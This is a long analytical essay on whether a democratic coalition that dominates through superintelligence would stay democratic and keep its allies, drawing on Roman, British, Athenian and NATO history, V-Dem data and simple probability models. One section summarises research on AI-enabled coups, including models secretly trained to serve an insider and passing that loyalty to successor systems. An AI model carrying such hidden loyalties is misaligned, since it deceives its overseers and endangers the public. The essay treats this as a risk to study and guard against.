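Rome destroyed Carthage, its old rival in the western Mediterranean, in 146 BC. About a century later, Sallust wrote in *The War with Jugurtha* that the senate and people had governed together with moderation before Carthage fell, because "fear of the enemy preserved the good morals of the state". Once that fear was gone, he wrote, the nobles abused their position and the people their liberty, and two parties tore the state apart.

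Machiavelli's *Discourses on the first Ten (Books) of Titus Livius* describes how an enemy can have this effect. The city of Veii attacked Rome while Rome's nobles and commoners were quarrelling, and expected an easy victory. The attack reunited the Romans, who won. Machiavelli concluded that idleness and peace usually divide republics, while fear and war unite them. But his example also counts against Sallust, because the quarrel took place more than three centuries before the fall of Carthage, when Rome had plenty of enemies, and the Romans didn't unite until one of them attacked.

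In *Spirit of the Laws* (1748), Montesquieu turned the idea into a general rule that republics "must have something to apprehend" (fear). He also thought size was dangerous. A large republic has very rich citizens and very powerful offices, and eventually someone seeks glory by oppressing everyone else. A small republic avoids this but falls to foreign armies. Montesquieu's solution was a confederation of small republics, which makes him a forerunner of those who now want a coalition to control AI.

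The political scientist Daniel Deudney brought these ideas together in *Bounding Power* (2007). People need protection both from violence between states and from despotism at home, and protection from one can expose them to the other. A country facing a dangerous neighbour raises armies and taxes and adopts emergency powers, all of which its ruler can use against its citizens. An outside threat may unite a republic, as Machiavelli said, while also making a dictatorship easier to set up.

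Deudney's remedy is an order in which the parts restrain each other, which he calls "negarchy" to distinguish it from anarchy and hierarchy. Inoguchi (2008) explains in a review of *Bounding Power* that the restraints can come from circumstances, such as a geographical barrier or a lack of advanced weapons. Where circumstances don't provide them, people have to build them. Deudney's main example, set out earlier in *The Philadelphian system*, is the American union between 1787 and 1861. The states kept their own militias, and no president had an army large enough to subdue them all. The arrangement prevented a national despotism, but it left slavery in place and ended in civil war.

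Deudney also argues that as technology extends the reach of violence, mutual restraint has to cover larger areas, and eventually the world. Inoguchi objects that Deudney's book doesn't make clear how to establish worldwide restraint without a lot of bloodshed or a rigid hierarchy. An AI coalition that planned to dominate first and share power later would have the same difficulty.

If Sallust was right, checks on rulers should weaken after a rival disappears. If the effect Deudney describes is stronger, those checks should weaken when a threat grows and recover when it fades.

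### Rome, Britain and the United States

Rome seems at first to fit Sallust's account well. In 133 BC, thirteen years after the fall of Carthage, senators and their followers killed Tiberius Gracchus, an elected official who had tried to redistribute public land. Sulla marched an army on Rome in 88 BC, Julius Caesar did the same in 49 BC, and Augustus was in sole control by 27 BC.

The timing is less convincing than it first appears. Rome had already crippled Carthage by 201 BC, so the worst of the danger had passed 55 years before Sallust's turning point. And one of the most damaging steps came when Romans were terrified of an enemy. In 105 BC, migrating northern tribes destroyed two Roman armies at Arausio, in what is now southern France. Voters responded by electing the general Marius consul, with command of the army, five years in a row, although the law was meant to prevent such repeated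 terms.

Sallust himself gives other causes. A few men controlled the treasury, the provinces and the high offices, and generals shared the spoils of war with their friends. While soldiers were away fighting, powerful neighbours drove their parents and children off their land. Marius then recruited men who had no land, and who looked to their general for a farm when they retired. According to the historian Appian, all but one of Sulla's senior officers refused to march on Rome, but the ordinary soldiers went with him. The state had also become less dependent on its citizens' money, because it stopped collecting its direct tax from them after plundering Macedon in 167 BC.

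Britain became much more democratic at home during the decades when it had least to fear from abroad, roughly the opposite of what Sallust would have predicted. After defeating Napoleon in 1815, it had the world's strongest navy and soon its largest industrial economy. The government was harsh at first. It suspended protection against arbitrary imprisonment in 1817, and in 1819 cavalry charged a peaceful crowd in Manchester and killed at least 15 people. But Parliament extended the vote in 1832, 1867 and 1884, after which about 60% of men had it.

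The British case is also an imperfect test. Britain dominated the seas but could not have conquered France or Russia, so it never had anything like a decisive strategic advantage. The Channel let it rely on a navy, which is of little use for controlling people in inland cities such as Manchester. Governments needed Parliament's consent every year to raise taxes and keep an army, and many politicians supported reform out of fear, mainly of a revolution at home like those in France rather than of foreign rivals.

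The United States had a monopoly on nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, and no other country came close to it in military power after the Soviet Union broke up in 1991. During the Cold War, fear of communism led to loyalty investigations of government employees and secret FBI campaigns against political groups. Rivalry with the Soviet Union also helped the civil rights movement, because segregation embarrassed the United States abroad. The Justice Department told the Supreme Court about this embarrassment in 1952.

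V-Dem's Liberal Democracy Index, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines free elections with checks on the government, offers a rough test. *Democracy Report 2026*, V-Dem's annual assessment (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026), puts the United States at 0.85 before Donald Trump's first term. The score was about 0.73 in 1976, in the middle of the Cold War, so American democracy was stronger a quarter of a century after the Soviet Union collapsed than when the rivalry was intense. A steep decline began only after 2016, as China was becoming a serious rival.

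A defender of Sallust could reply that corruption takes time, and that American parties slowly stopped cooperating without a common enemy. Rachel Myrick tested part of this in *Do External Threats Unite or Divide?* (2021), using speeches in Congress, opinion polls and an experiment in which people read about a threat from China. She found that outside threats did little to reduce polarisation. Nord and colleagues point to a more specific cause, a nationalist movement taking over one of the parties in a rigid two-party system.

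After the fall of a rival, republican government collapsed in Rome, democracy grew in Britain, and the United States showed no obvious change for 25 years. These are only three cases, and none involved worldwide dominance, so they show at most that dominance doesn't reliably destroy a republic. The outcomes are better explained by whose cooperation the rulers needed. British ministers depended on taxpayers, voters and a quiet workforce, while Roman generals needed only their own soldiers, whose loyalty they could secure with land.

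### When rulers need fewer people

South Korea showed how much it can matter when soldiers resist orders. In December 2024 President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent soldiers to parliament. Many of them moved slowly or avoided using force, and enough legislators got into the building to vote the order down less than three hours after Yoon announced it. Autonomous drones under his personal command would have carried out his orders without that delay or restraint.

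*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, is the most detailed account of this danger. It points out that anyone seizing power has always needed many helpers, from soldiers who follow orders to officials who keep the state running. AI could replace those helpers, and the paper identifies three ways this could let a small group take over.

The first is open loyalty to a leader. A head of government could replace soldiers and civil servants with AI systems that follow the leader's instructions, even illegal ones. The leader wouldn't need to hide the replacements if they were legal, and each one, taken alone, might not look like a coup.

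Secret loyalty would be harder to notice. Someone at an AI company could train a model to serve them while it appears to behave normally. If that model then helped design its successors, it could pass the loyalty on, and military systems built years later might have it too.

The third risk is exclusive access. If a few people control the only AI that is superhuman at hacking, weapons design or political strategy, they have the equivalent of a huge expert staff that nobody else can hire. They could use it to plan a coup, and rival institutions would have no comparable help in detecting it.

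These dangers are greatest when AI does what its controllers want, so the usual simplifying assumption that it will is pessimistic here. The paper's remedies also depend on being able to control AI. Developers could train systems to refuse to help with a coup, outside auditors could look for secret loyalties, and governments could ensure that several institutions have access to the most capable models. A robot soldier that reliably refused illegal orders would be a better safeguard than a frightened conscript. But whoever can rewrite the robots' instructions can remove the refusal from all of them at once, whereas Yoon would have had to win over his soldiers.

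Amodei, who wants to arm democracies, reaches a similar view in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026). He says that AI tools need so few people to operate that a democratic government could use them to get around the safeguards that stop it from turning its army on its own population. His main worry is that with too few "fingers on the button", a handful of people could run a drone army without anyone else's cooperation. He would ban domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda outright, but would allow autonomous weapons with caution because he thinks democracies need them for defence.

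Amodei ranks democracies that are competitive in AI as the second most worrying group, after the Chinese Communist Party and ahead of AI companies like his own. This concern is in tension with his wish for a democratic coalition to dominate, because the strong AI weapons a coalition needs to contain its rivals would also let one of its leaders escape control at home.

Governments depend on their citizens for taxes as well as for force. In *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine compare a state funded by AI to one funded by oil. A government that gets its money from citizens' work has a reason to educate them and listen to their complaints, and much less reason if its revenue comes from data centres. Norway became rich from oil and remained a democracy, which suggests that institutions can survive if they are strong before the money arrives. But Norway still needs its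 citizens to staff its police and army, whereas a state with advanced AI might not.

Dominance would increase the danger of a domestic takeover. A state that still faces strong rivals has some reason to avoid chaos at home, and its opposition can hope for shelter or help abroad. If the state had disarmed everyone else, nobody outside it could reverse a takeover.

### How often democracies lapse

*How Democracies Prevail* (Vanessa Boese and colleagues, 2021) counts 36 breakdowns of democracy between 1993 and 2019. About 90 democracies existed in a typical year of that period, so roughly 1.5% broke down each year. At that rate, a democracy has a 14% chance of breaking down within ten years and a 30% chance within 24.

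The countries most likely to found a coalition have done much better. Forethought's nine proposed founders are the eight likely coalition members plus New Zealand. None has stopped being a democracy since South Korea became one in the late 1980s, a record of about 340 country-years. If the true rate of failure were above 0.9% a year, the chance of seeing no failures in that time would have been less than 5%. Even a 0.9% rate would give each country a 20% chance of lapsing over 24 years, so the record is reassuring but doesn't rule out a substantial risk. The record also comes entirely from a time when rulers needed human soldiers.

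Nord and colleagues report that the democracy index for the United States, the coalition's largest member, fell from 0.79 in 2023 to 0.57 in 2025, about its level in 1965. Most of the fall came in 2025, when the country dropped from 20th to 51st out of 179. That year's fall was the largest in American data going back to 1789. Hungary took about four years to fall as far under Viktor Orbán, and India and Turkey took about a decade.

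| United States | Earlier score | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal Democracy Index | 0.79 (2023) | 0.57 |
| Checks by the legislature | 0.86 (2024) | 0.61 |
| Checks by the courts | 0.90 (2024) | 0.84 |
| Civil rights and equality before the law | 0.94 (2023) | 0.82 |

Congress is the main reason that oversight of President Trump is weak. In 2025 it passed 49 laws, nearly all on minor matters, while Trump signed 225 executive orders. The administration cancelled or redirected money that Congress had approved, and Trump dismissed inspectors general at at least 17 agencies. Such weak oversight would matter a great deal if the same president controlled the first superintelligence.

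Verfassungsblog, a site on constitutional law, notes that V-Dem still classes the United States as an electoral democracy, with free and fair elections. However, V-Dem rescores elections only in years when they are held, so its 2025 election scores reflect the 2024 vote. Its next report should be the first to cover the November 2026 midterms. The scores also rest on experts' judgements, and experts may have overreacted to a president they dislike. But the dismissals and the unspent money are documented, and a coalition that admitted only what V-Dem calls liberal democracies would currently have to leave out the United States.

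Democracies can recover from decline, and Nord and colleagues list ten countries that are doing so. In five of them, including Brazil and Poland, the decline stopped before democracy broke down, and three others restored democracy soon after a breakdown. In most of these cases the government lost an election and left office. A leader with an AI army and a decisive strategic advantage might not have to leave, so a decline at that point could be permanent even in a country that would normally have recovered within a decade.

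### Whether nine countries are safer than one

MacAskill argues in *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think* that any one democracy has a reasonable chance of becoming authoritarian during the transition to superintelligence, but that five democracies are unlikely to all do so. He doesn't give a number, but if each country had a 30% chance, independently of the others, all five would become authoritarian 0.2% of the time and a majority would 16% of the time. The 16% figure is more relevant if the five decide by majority.

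With nine members, the chance that exactly k of them lapse is

C(9, k) × 0.3ᵏ × 0.7⁹⁻ᵏ,

where C(9, k) is the number of ways to choose k countries out of nine. Adding up the results for five, six, seven, eight and nine gives 9.9%. By this measure a coalition is three times as safe as a single country. The same formula gives a 96% chance that at least one member lapses, so the coalition would almost certainly have to live with an autocracy among its members, or expel one.

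The calculation treats the nine countries' risks as independent, but the same event could push several of them towards autocracy together. A war or mass unemployment caused by AI would affect them all. If they all bought military AI from the same company, a secret loyalty in its model would be present in all nine armies. Democracy Without Borders lists the ten countries that V-Dem newly identified as becoming more autocratic in 2025, and they include two of the nine, the United States and Britain. Two cases are too few to establish a common cause, but they don't show that the risks are independent either.

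One way to model a shared shock is to suppose that good and bad times are equally likely, and that each member's risk is higher in bad times. Within either kind of period the countries are still independent. In every row of this table, each country's overall risk is 30%:

| Each member's risk | Chance that a majority of nine lapses |
|---|---|
| 30% whatever happens | 10% |
| 20% in good times, 40% in bad | 14% |
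| 10% in good times, 50% in bad | 25% |
| 0% in good times, 60% in bad | 37% |
| All nine lapse together or none does | 30% |

A moderate shock shared by all members removes most of the benefit of a coalition. If the shock raises each member's risk of lapsing from democracy above 50%, a majority of the coalition is even more likely to lapse than a single country. Adding countries that would respond to the same crisis in the same way therefore helps very little.

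Unequal power can remove the benefit even without a shock. If one member has more than half the votes and a simple majority decides, the other eight can't outvote it, and the risk is back to 30%. Forethought's draft treaty would put the United States in that position for ordinary decisions, but major decisions would also need the votes of six of the nine founders. An autocratic American government could get those votes from other autocracies only if at least five of its eight partners had become autocratic too. The chance of the United States and at least five partners all becoming autocratic is 1.7% if the risks are independent. The six-founder rule is a useful protection only if the American government still obeys the treaty when that is inconvenient.

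Montesquieu wrote that if a usurper takes over some members of a confederation, those still free can resist "with forces independent of those which he had usurped". By this reasoning, America's partners in an AI coalition would need more than votes. They would need their own data centres, copies of the models that they could run, and defences that did not rely on American software. Even then, they might not stay united long enough to use them.

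### What leaders want, and what partners would demand

Forethought gives two further reasons to trust a coalition that don't depend on countries ceasing to be democratic independently of one another. MacAskill points out that few leaders of democracies want to become autocrats, so the median leader in a group is much less likely to want to than a leader picked at random. If one leader in ten wanted to, the chance that at least five of nine would want to at the same time is about 1 in 1,100.

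The figure assumes equal votes and describes only one moment, but leaders change. If a country has five leaders over twenty years, and each has a 10% chance of wanting autocracy, the chance that at least one does is 41%. Control of a superintelligence would probably attract more such people to politics. And the median leader is no protection if a leader who wants autocracy runs the country with most of the chips.

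Forethought's other reason seems stronger. Each government would fear domination by the others, so all of them would want checks built into the project. MacAskill expects that when several countries write the AI's constitution together, they will agree that the AI must not help anyone stage a coup in the United States or elsewhere. Such a rule would reduce each country's risk of ceasing to be democratic and limit the damage if one did. A purely American project would have no participant with the same interest in protecting Americans from their president.

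But governments also share interests that conflict with those of their own voters. After 1815 the monarchs of Europe cooperated to put down revolutions, and Austrian troops restored the king of Naples to absolute power in 1821. Nine leaders who all wanted to stay in office might similarly agree on a constitution that banned military coups but let an elected government watch its opponents. They would be less likely to agree to this if legislatures had to approve the text and opposition parties could read it.

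A coalition is therefore probably safer than a single state, but by much less than the threefold improvement in the simple calculation. Most of the advantage would come from rules the partners insist on before any of them has a decisive lead, and from their ability to enforce those rules afterwards.

### Signs to watch for

Some warning signs would show up well before a lapse:

- The number of people whose cooperation a government needs in order to use force at home. A fall from thousands to a few dozen would be alarming even if no law had changed and the government had behaved well so far.
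- Who can alter the instructions of military and police AI. It is a bad sign if the head of government can do so without a second institution's approval, or if courts and opposition legislators can't see the changes.
- Pressure on journalists and civic groups. Among the 44 countries that V-Dem finds are becoming more autocratic, 73% have increased media censorship and 68% have increased repression of civil society, while only about half have undermined elections. Anyone who waits for a rigged election may notice too late.
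- Whether the legislature investigates the government and whether the government obeys the courts. On V-Dem's scale from 0 to 4, the American score for legislative investigation fell from 3.7 in 2023 to 2.3 in 2025.
- Declines in several coalition members at the same time, particularly if they use the same AI supplier.
- Whether the smaller partners can run their copies of the models, and shut down the project's data centres, without American help. They could find out with a drill, and a refusal to allow one would be informative too.

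## Whether a winning alliance holds together

Smaller partners can restrain the leader of an alliance only while they stay united and the leader still needs something from them. Victory tends to end both. Wartime allies of similar strength have usually fallen out within a few years of winning. Where one ally was much stronger than the rest, the alliance could survive as that ally's empire. NATO did better, since it outlived the Soviet Union and its members can still refuse American requests. A coalition that won a race to superintelligence would probably be more unequal than any of these alliances. Its smaller members should therefore worry more about having to stay on the leader's terms than about a break-up.

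### Why winners drop their partners

The political scientist William Riker argued in *The Theory of Political Coalitions* (1962) that each member of a coalition gets more of a fixed prize when there are fewer members to share it, so members should want a coalition just large enough to win. He called this the size principle.

Suppose three allies have 30, 25 and 20 units of strength, the rest of the world has 25, and winning takes more than half of the total. If the allies divide the spoils in proportion to strength, the strongest gets 30/75, or 40%. Without the weakest ally, the other two would still have enough to win, with 55 units, and the strongest would get 30/55, or about 55%. The middle ally's share would rise from 33% to 45%, so both have a reason to drop the weakest. Now suppose AI raises the strongest ally's strength from 30 units to 100 and no one else's changes. The strongest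 ally then has more than half of the new total of 170 and can win alone. The United States would be in a similar position if AGI raised its share of world output from a quarter to well over half.

Riker's proof assumes that everyone knows how much strength they need to win. When they are unsure, he expected them to keep extra partners as insurance. This gives partners some protection from being dropped during an AI race, when nobody knows whether Dutch machines or Korean memory chips will turn out to be essential, but much less afterwards.

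The proof also assumes that one member's gain is another's loss, which is a poor description of wealth after an intelligence explosion. The United States produces about $30 trillion a year and the eight other proposed founders about $20 trillion between them. If the American economy grew a hundredfold, doubling its partners' incomes would cost it less than 1% of its output. Votes are closer to Riker's fixed prize, because if American and German leaders want different values in the AI's constitution, at least one has to give way. The leading country therefore has much more reason to take away its partners' say than their benefits.

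Stephen Walt's *Why Alliances Endure or Collapse* (1997) covers a wider range of forces. The table applies his main ones to an AI coalition:

| What affects an alliance | Effect of a decisive lead in AI |
|---|---|
| A shared threat | It ends once the leader can disarm its rivals |
| Trust that allies will keep their word | Partners can no longer punish the leader for breaking it |
| Politics at home | A new president can drop a predecessor's commitments at little cost |
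| A strong member that leads | It can reward loyalty and punish defection more easily, but has less need to do either |
| Joint institutions | They matter if the AI project runs through them, and become a formality if it doesn't |
| Shared values and identity | Little immediate change |

Shared values are the most durable of these, and they could matter a lot. Most Americans would presumably object to coercing Canada even if it were easy. But a partner that relies on shared values is relying on the leading nation's goodwill.

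### Why a leader might restrain itself

In *After Victory* (2001), John Ikenberry asked why some states that win major wars give up part of their freedom of action. A state that emerges far stronger than the others can dominate them, withdraw, or build an order that they accept. To build one, it ties itself to rules and joint institutions that give weaker states regular influence over its decisions. In return, they accept its leadership, so it doesn't have to force them to follow.

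The leader also benefits, because it expects its advantage to shrink and the institutions it designs at its peak may go on serving it later. Ikenberry's best example is the United States after 1945, which joined NATO and kept troops in Europe under a shared command. He thought democracies were better at building such institutions than autocracies, because allies can see how a democracy makes decisions and can lobby its legislature and press.

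Randall Schweller objected in a review that institutions don't really restrain a state that powerful when it cares enough about the outcome. The Iraq war supports his objection, since the United States invaded in 2003 without United Nations authorisation and despite French and German opposition.

A government that expects its lead in AI to grow or last forever doesn't need insurance against decline, and it gains little from winning its partners' consent if superintelligence makes coercion easy. Ikenberry's bargain is therefore most likely before the leader is confident of winning.

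### Allies of similar strength

Britain, Austria, Russia and Prussia agreed at Chaumont in March 1814 to fight Napoleon together and to remain allies for twenty years. Fear of him had kept them from quarrelling over Poland, which Russia wanted, and Saxony, which Prussia wanted. By January 1815 Napoleon was in exile, and Britain and Austria had signed a secret treaty with defeated France to resist Russia and Prussia, by force if necessary. This is close to what Riker would predict, and he used the case himself.

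The four powers compromised within weeks, and Napoleon's return in March reunited them. A shared fear of revolution then partly replaced the fear of France. They held regular congresses and admitted France in 1818, but Britain disliked intervening against revolutions abroad and drifted away in the early 1820s. Still, an alliance can loosen without its members becoming enemies, and no two of the great powers fought each other until the Crimean War, almost forty years after Napoleon's defeat.

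The Allies of the First World War did worse. During the war, they had set aside their disagreements about what to do with Germany, and the United States had set aside its reluctance to stay involved in Europe. France wanted to separate the Rhineland from Germany as a permanent barrier, but dropped the demand in 1919 because Britain and the United States promised to defend it against a German attack. The American Senate then rejected the peace treaty and never voted on the promise to France. Britain's promise depended on America's, so France lost both. Each country then looked after its own security, and in 1923 French troops occupied the Ruhr, Germany's industrial centre, without British support. Italy and Japan, which had been on the winning side, fought against their former allies in the Second World War.

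During the Second World War, the Soviet Union and the Western powers suppressed their hostility and their disputes over Poland and the future of Germany. Their alliance gave way to the Cold War so quickly that by June 1948 the Soviet Union was blocking the land routes to West Berlin.

America's treatment of Britain after the same war is a closer parallel to an AI coalition. British scientists had helped build the atomic bomb, and the Quebec Agreement still gave Britain a veto over its use. In 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill agreed that full cooperation would continue after Japan's defeat. Two years later Congress, most of whose members had never heard of these agreements, banned sharing nuclear secrets with any other country. Britain gave up its veto in January 1948.

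Britain had meanwhile decided to build its own bomb. It tested one in 1952 and a hydrogen bomb in 1957, and the United States resumed close nuclear cooperation in 1958. Britain kept American friendship and protection throughout, but it lost its say over the decisive technology once the project no longer needed its scientists. It regained some access after showing that it could build the weapons alone. A country that fell behind in a fast intelligence explosion might not have twelve years to catch up.

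### An alliance that became an empire

After driving back a Persian invasion, Athens and many cities around the Aegean formed the Delian League in 478 BC to continue the war. Members supplied ships or money, and Athens commanded. The Persian threat had suppressed both the rivalry between Athens and Sparta and the smaller cities' wish to run their own affairs.

As the Persian threat receded, Athens and Sparta, which were about equally strong, became enemies and were at war by about 460 BC. Athens gradually turned the Delian League, its alliance with weaker cities, into an empire. When Naxos tried to leave the league around 470 BC, Athens besieged it and forced it back in. The historian Thucydides thought the allies were partly to blame, because most preferred paying money to serving on ships. Their payments built up the Athenian navy, and they had no forces of their own when they rebelled.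 A country that supplies chips and money to an American AI project, but never trains or runs a frontier model itself, would be making the same mistake.

An alliance that lasts may therefore have lasted for a bad reason. The clearest test is what happens to a member that refuses:

| Member | What it did | What the leader did |
|---|---|---|
| Naxos, about 470 BC | Tried to leave the Delian League | Besieged it and forced it back in |
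| Hungary, 1956 | Announced that it was leaving the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact | Invaded and installed a new government |
| France, 1966 | Left NATO's joint command and told foreign troops to go | Withdrew its troops within about a year |

Unlike Naxos and Hungary, France had its own nuclear weapons and was staying in the alliance itself. Trying to force it back would also have alarmed every other member, and the United States needed them all against the Soviet Union. The United States had good reasons for restraint that might not apply after a decisive victory in AI.

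An alliance's leading country can also coerce its allies without sending troops. When Britain and France attacked Egypt in 1956 to regain control of the Suez Canal, the United States refused to support the falling pound until Britain agreed to withdraw. Britain was still a free country, but it couldn't continue without American money.

### NATO after 1991

NATO outlasted the Soviet Union and has grown from 16 members in 1993 to 32 now, which counts against the view that alliances survive only on shared threats. Kenneth Waltz, the leading theorist of that view, predicted in 1993 that NATO had only years left.

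The Soviet threat had suppressed both arguments about who should pay for Europe's defence and unease about a powerful Germany. The arguments came back, but the unease gave members another reason to keep an alliance that included both Germany and the United States. New tasks in Bosnia, Kosovo and Afghanistan partly replaced defence against the Soviet Union, and former Soviet allies wanted to join as insurance against Russia. NATO also had a staff, shared procedures and a command, so using it again was easier than setting up something new. This supports both Walt's point about institutions and Ikenberry's about a leader that accepts some limits.

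But the victory of 1991 was far from complete. Russia kept thousands of nuclear warheads, and the United States continued to use European bases and troops. NATO shows that an alliance can survive the loss of its main enemy, but its other members remained useful to the United States. Even this alliance doesn't fully protect its members from their leader. In January 2025 Donald Trump refused to rule out using force to take Greenland from Denmark, a founding member of NATO.

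### The June 2026 restriction

The United States still relies on its partners for essential parts of the AI industry, so it probably treats them better now than it would after winning. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for every foreign national, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic then switched both off for all customers. The government believed that someone had found a way round Fable's safeguards. Anthropic called the problem narrow and no worse than the risks of models already on the market.

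The order made no exception for allies. Many allied governments were already using Mythos to look for weaknesses in critical computer systems, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*. A week before the order, a presidential memorandum had told American security agencies to make sure that no company could, without government approval, disable an AI system their forces relied on. Just Security points out that the government then made Anthropic disable a system its allies relied on.

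Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, said that a nation dependent on others for technology could be "unplugged overnight". Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's vice-president for technological sovereignty, called the order another wake-up call. Kerry (2026), in *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models*, compares the reaction to the anger over Edward Snowden's 2013 surveillance leaks, which Kerry dealt with as acting commerce secretary. President Obama assured Americans that the surveillance programme didn't apply to them, which alarmed people in other countries, and distrust of American technology lasted for years. Some 46 countries are now putting public money into about 135 projects to build their own AI capacity.

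The restriction ended in stages. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a small group of American cyber defenders and infrastructure providers that the government considered trustworthy (Fortune, 2026). It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after 18 days. Fable 5 returned worldwide from 1 July, but according to ICT Business' *US Lifts Export Controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 AI Models*, Mythos 5 stayed limited to approved organisations while Anthropic discussed wider access with the government.

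The Express Tribune's *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (2026) describes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter ending the controls. According to the letter, Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on procedures for future models. Lutnick reserved the right to bring the controls back if circumstances changed. Allies regained access to Fable, but were not promised that they would keep it or be warned before losing it.

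The US government was reacting to a security scare and wasn't trying to shed its partners, so the episode is weak evidence that it would abandon them after winning. It is stronger evidence that a partner's access is insecure without an agreement, since one department could end it with a letter even while the government was asking the same countries to adopt American AI.

Partners with their own models would be harder to dominate but could leave more easily. Kerry doubts that any country can become fully independent, because even the United States and China rely on others for parts of the AI supply chain. That mutual dependence currently protects the smaller partners, but AI-run factories could end it.

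### The letter about China's organisation

In August 2026 Reuters obtained a draft State Department letter to the 35 countries that had signed the American AI Opportunity Statement (*US to warn partners they cannot join AI coalition*, Jerusalem Post). Officials wrote that "to be part of everything is to be part of nothing," and that signing the Pax Silica declaration was a commitment incompatible with membership of rival initiatives. The draft didn't name China, but it was plainly about WAICO.

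It is not publicly known whether the State Department sent the letter. Азаттык Азия's *Pax Silica или WAICO* (2026), published by Radio Free Europe's Central Asian service, still described it as unsent on 7 September. It also cites a local report that Paul Kapur, a senior American diplomat, had raised Kazakhstan's membership of both groups in person in late August. If the United States was trying to make Kazakhstan choose, it hadn't succeeded by 22 October, when RUSI's *Why Kazakhstan Joined Both the American and Chinese AI Initiatives* found Kazakhstan still in both.

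Kazakhstan can hold out because each side has something to gain from it. The United States wants its critical minerals, and neighbouring China can supply it with technology instead. But it depends on the United States for chips. Its national supercomputers use Nvidia processors, and the first started late because the country had to wait for an American export licence. Neighbouring Uzbekistan, which has joined only WAICO, takes a similar view. In August, an aide to its president said the country wanted both American companies' chips and models, which were the most advanced, and China's open-source models, which were much cheaper, according to Eurasianet's *US effort to pressure Central Asian states on AI development falling flat* (2026).

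China may not be a dependable alternative either, since Beijing is considering limits on foreign access to some of its leading models. Even so, a second supplier gives a small country bargaining power. If coalition partners give up that supplier in return for American access, they weaken their position before the race is over, as France did when it gave up its claim to the Rhineland. If the coalition wins decisively, they will lose the second supplier anyway.

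### Promises to partners that the leader no longer needs

A simple model shows when a leader motivated only by self-interest would keep its word. Let g be what it gains at once by breaking a promise, and b the value each year of what its partners would then stop supplying. Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be how much it cares about each year compared with the year before. It keeps the promise if

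g ≤ bδ / (1 − δ).

The right-hand side is the value today of all the cooperation the leader would lose, starting next year. If g is 10, b is 2 and δ is 0.9, the leader would gain 10 and lose 18 by breaking its promise, so it keeps it. If AI then replaces most of the partners' engineers and chip factories, b might fall to 0.5. The loss would then be only 4.5, so the leader would do better to break the promise, even if it was sincere when it made it.

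One remedy is to make promises that are easy to keep, which keeps g low. A leader a hundred times richer than today could easily afford to provide an income for partner countries, so that promise is fairly believable. A promise to let partners overrule the leader on the AI's values is much less believable, because the leader may badly want to break it.

Another is to make sure that people inside the leading country would lose from a breach. In 1672 Charles II of England stopped paying many of his lenders, who had no way to make him pay. After the revolution of 1688, Parliament controlled taxation, and the government's lenders had allies there. Douglass North and Barry Weingast argue in *Constitutions and Commitment* (1989) that this made the government's promises believable, and its debt rose from about £1 million to about £17 million in nine years. A coalition could copy this with a treaty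 that the American Senate ratifies, Congress writes into domestic law, and partners can enforce in American courts. The Senate never ratified America's 1919 guarantee to France. Even with all three steps, the protection would fail if the president stopped obeying Congress and the courts, which is when partners would need it most.

AI lets the leader of an alliance make a kind of promise that earlier leaders couldn't. The members could write the treaty into the AI's constitution and train the AI to refuse orders that break the terms, such as an order to disable a partner's defences. The promise would hold even if the leader stopped caring about its partners, but only if the leader couldn't retrain the system alone. To prevent that, partners would need physical control over part of the system, perhaps through kill switches or model weights split between countries.

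They would have to get that control early. The Netherlands can ask for it now as a condition of licensing exports of its chipmaking machines, but once American factories can make chips without those machines, it will have much less to offer in return.

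## How dominant democracies have governed people without a vote

Dominant democracies have massacred people who had no vote, let millions of them starve and, in a few cases, helped them rebuild and then left. How well people fared depended heavily on what their rulers needed from them and on how hard it was to keep ruling them. A coalition with superintelligence would need very little from outsiders and could rule them easily, so even the good cases are less reassuring than they look.

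### Athens and its subject cities

Male citizens of Athens voted directly on how to treat the cities in their empire. Mytilene, on the island of Lesbos, rebelled in 428 BC, during Athens's war with Sparta. After it surrendered, the assembly voted to kill every adult man there and enslave the women and children. The next day many Athenians regretted the decision, and the assembly debated it again.

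In *The Mitylenian Debate*, Thucydides reports that both main speakers appealed to Athens's interests. Cleon, who wanted the killings, said that the empire was a despotism over unwilling subjects and that pity would ruin it. Diodotus replied that rebels who expected death anyway would hold out to the end, leaving Athens with a ruined town that paid no revenue. He added that the common people in other subject cities, who mostly favoured Athens, would turn against it too. Diodotus won by a narrow majority, and a second ship arrived just in time to stop the massacre.

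The Athenians still executed more than a thousand men as ringleaders. They also divided most of Lesbos into 3,000 plots and gave 2,700 of them to Athenian citizens, who collected two minae a year from the Lesbians farming each one. This rent came to 90 talents a year, compared with the roughly 600 a year that all of Athens's allies together paid when the war began. Many of the citizens who voted on Mytilene's fate could therefore profit from it.

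Melos, a neutral island, fared worse in 416 BC. Athenian envoys demanded tribute and refused to discuss justice, which they said mattered only between equals in power. The Melians offered friendship and neutrality, but the envoys said accepting would make Athens look weak to its subjects. After a siege, the Athenians killed the men, enslaved the women and children, and sent 500 settlers. Melos had never paid Athens anything, so Athens lost no revenue by destroying it.

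### British rule in India

In *Of the Government of Dependencies by a Free State*, John Stuart Mill defended British rule in India but explained why such rule tends to go wrong. Mill had spent most of his career at the East India Company, which governed much of India until 1858. He thought it was legitimate for foreigners to rule peoples he considered unready to govern themselves, provided this was the best way to help them advance.

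Mill wrote that a government "is despotism" when it answers to a different people from the one it governs. British voters didn't know what made Indians prosper or suffer, so they couldn't tell good administrators from bad. When they interfered, they usually did so to impose English ideas, such as teaching the Bible in government schools, or to help British settlers, who had friends and newspapers at home. Rich Indian landholders could also find advocates in Parliament, but poor Indians could not.

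John Stuart Mill proposed leaving the government of dependencies to career officials with no duty except to the people they governed, while politicians at home could only inspect and veto. He based this on the East India Company, which had employed him. The company's record is poor support for the idea, because it already controlled Bengal's revenues when a famine killed millions there in 1769–70.

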